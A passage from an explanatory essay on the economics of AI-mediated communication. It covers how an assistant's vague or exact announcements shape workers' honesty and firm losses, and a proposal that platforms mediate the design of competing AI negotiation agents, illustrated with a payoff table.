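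The policy still leaves workers worse off than if they had talked directly without any information about θ. The firm's loss falls by 0.2 per cent, but the workers' average loss rises by 0.9 per cent (own calculations). In direct talk, workers expect θ to be 1.18, so they always reveal their preferences. Under the firm's policy, they stop revealing them whenever the assistant announces a θ above 1.30. Workers benefit more than the firm does when a colleague accommodates their preferences, so the firm is willing to give up some reports of preferences in exchange for better information about the project.

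The exact announcements cause the harm, not the vague one. If the assistant always announced θ exactly, the workers' loss would rise by 4.3 per cent. If the workers could refuse to use the assistant, the firm would have to widen the vague range to about 1.06–1.34, but would still gain a little (own calculations).

Vagueness is useful to the firm only when coordination accounts for less than about 41 per cent of the loss. Above that share, a worker who knows a colleague's preferences adjusts to them so much that the firm would prefer not to have those preferences reported. The firm then does best to announce θ exactly, which also benefits the workers.

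Forwarding the reports adds nothing in any of these cases. Two workers who heard the same announcement and then talked directly would have the same reports to choose from, with the same consequences. Sinchaisri and Wang point out that the benefit comes from the information about the project, and that a human manager with that information could provide the same benefit.

Most of the benefit also has little to do with honesty. In one numerical example, θ is between 1 and 2 and coordination counts for 30 per cent. Announcing θ exactly lowers the firm's loss by about 3.3 per cent compared with direct talk. Designing the announcement to encourage fuller reports lowers it by another 0.07 per cent, and letting the assistant choose what to forward adds 0.02 per cent. These last two gains are larger when some workers want to move in the opposite direction from the firm and coordination matters heavily.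 In an example where coordination counts for 90 per cent, they are 4.9 and 2.0 per cent, though workers end up worse off than with exact announcements.

The assistant can also encourage honesty by asking for reports before it announces anything about θ. Suppose θ is between 0 and 2, and the assistant will say only whether it is above or below 1. A cautious worker who hears "below" before reporting expects θ to be 0.5 and wants to move in the opposite direction from the firm, so they would misreport local conditions. If the worker has to report first, they must allow for both possibilities. Honesty then hurts them if θ turns out to be low but helps three times as much if it turns out to be high, so they tell the truth (own calculation). The assistant doesn't have to hide or alter any report to achieve this.

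### Who could set the rules

A firm can impose a communication policy on its own staff, but no common employer can do this for agents that belong to different owners. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that someone should mediate how people design such agents, because otherwise each owner will choose features that help that owner but may harm everyone collectively.

In their example, two parties negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each party can use an expensive model or a cheap one. Party 2 can also strengthen its bargaining position by adding a tool that looks up market prices. The table lists Party 1's payoff first.

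| | Party 1: expensive | Party 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Party 2: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Party 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Party 2: expensive with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Party 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Party 1 does best with the cheap model, and Party 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other party does. They each get 3.90 this way, although both would get more if they used expensive models without the tool.

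If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose the cheap model, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but Party 2 loses 0.05. If Party 1 instead promised Party 2 a payment of 0.06 for leaving the tool out, Party 2 would accept without a ban, and both would be better off than before (own calculation). Someone would still have to check that the tool was off and make sure Party 1 paid.

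The ban improves the outcome by changing how the parties bargain, not by making their messages more truthful. The form of mediation discussed by Madmon and Tennenholtz that comes closest to improving communication is a platform that knows something the agents' owners don't and commits to a rule for what it tells the owners.

All of these proposals need an authority the parties trust, or at least one they can't avoid. A platform can ban a tool only if it controls which tools agents use. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority that could impose payments.

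A platform that does have this power may use it for its own benefit. In Guo and colleagues' model, the AI design that earns the platform the most can leave shoppers worse off than without AI. A platform that can change its rules at any time also lacks the fixed rule that mediation needs.

Critics may object that markets often correct such problems, and that a ban could suppress useful tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that mediation isn't always necessary and that researchers should develop ways to tell when it is. They also want mediators to explain their interventions, and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave no party worse off. Banning the price tool without compensating Party 2 would not meet that requirement.
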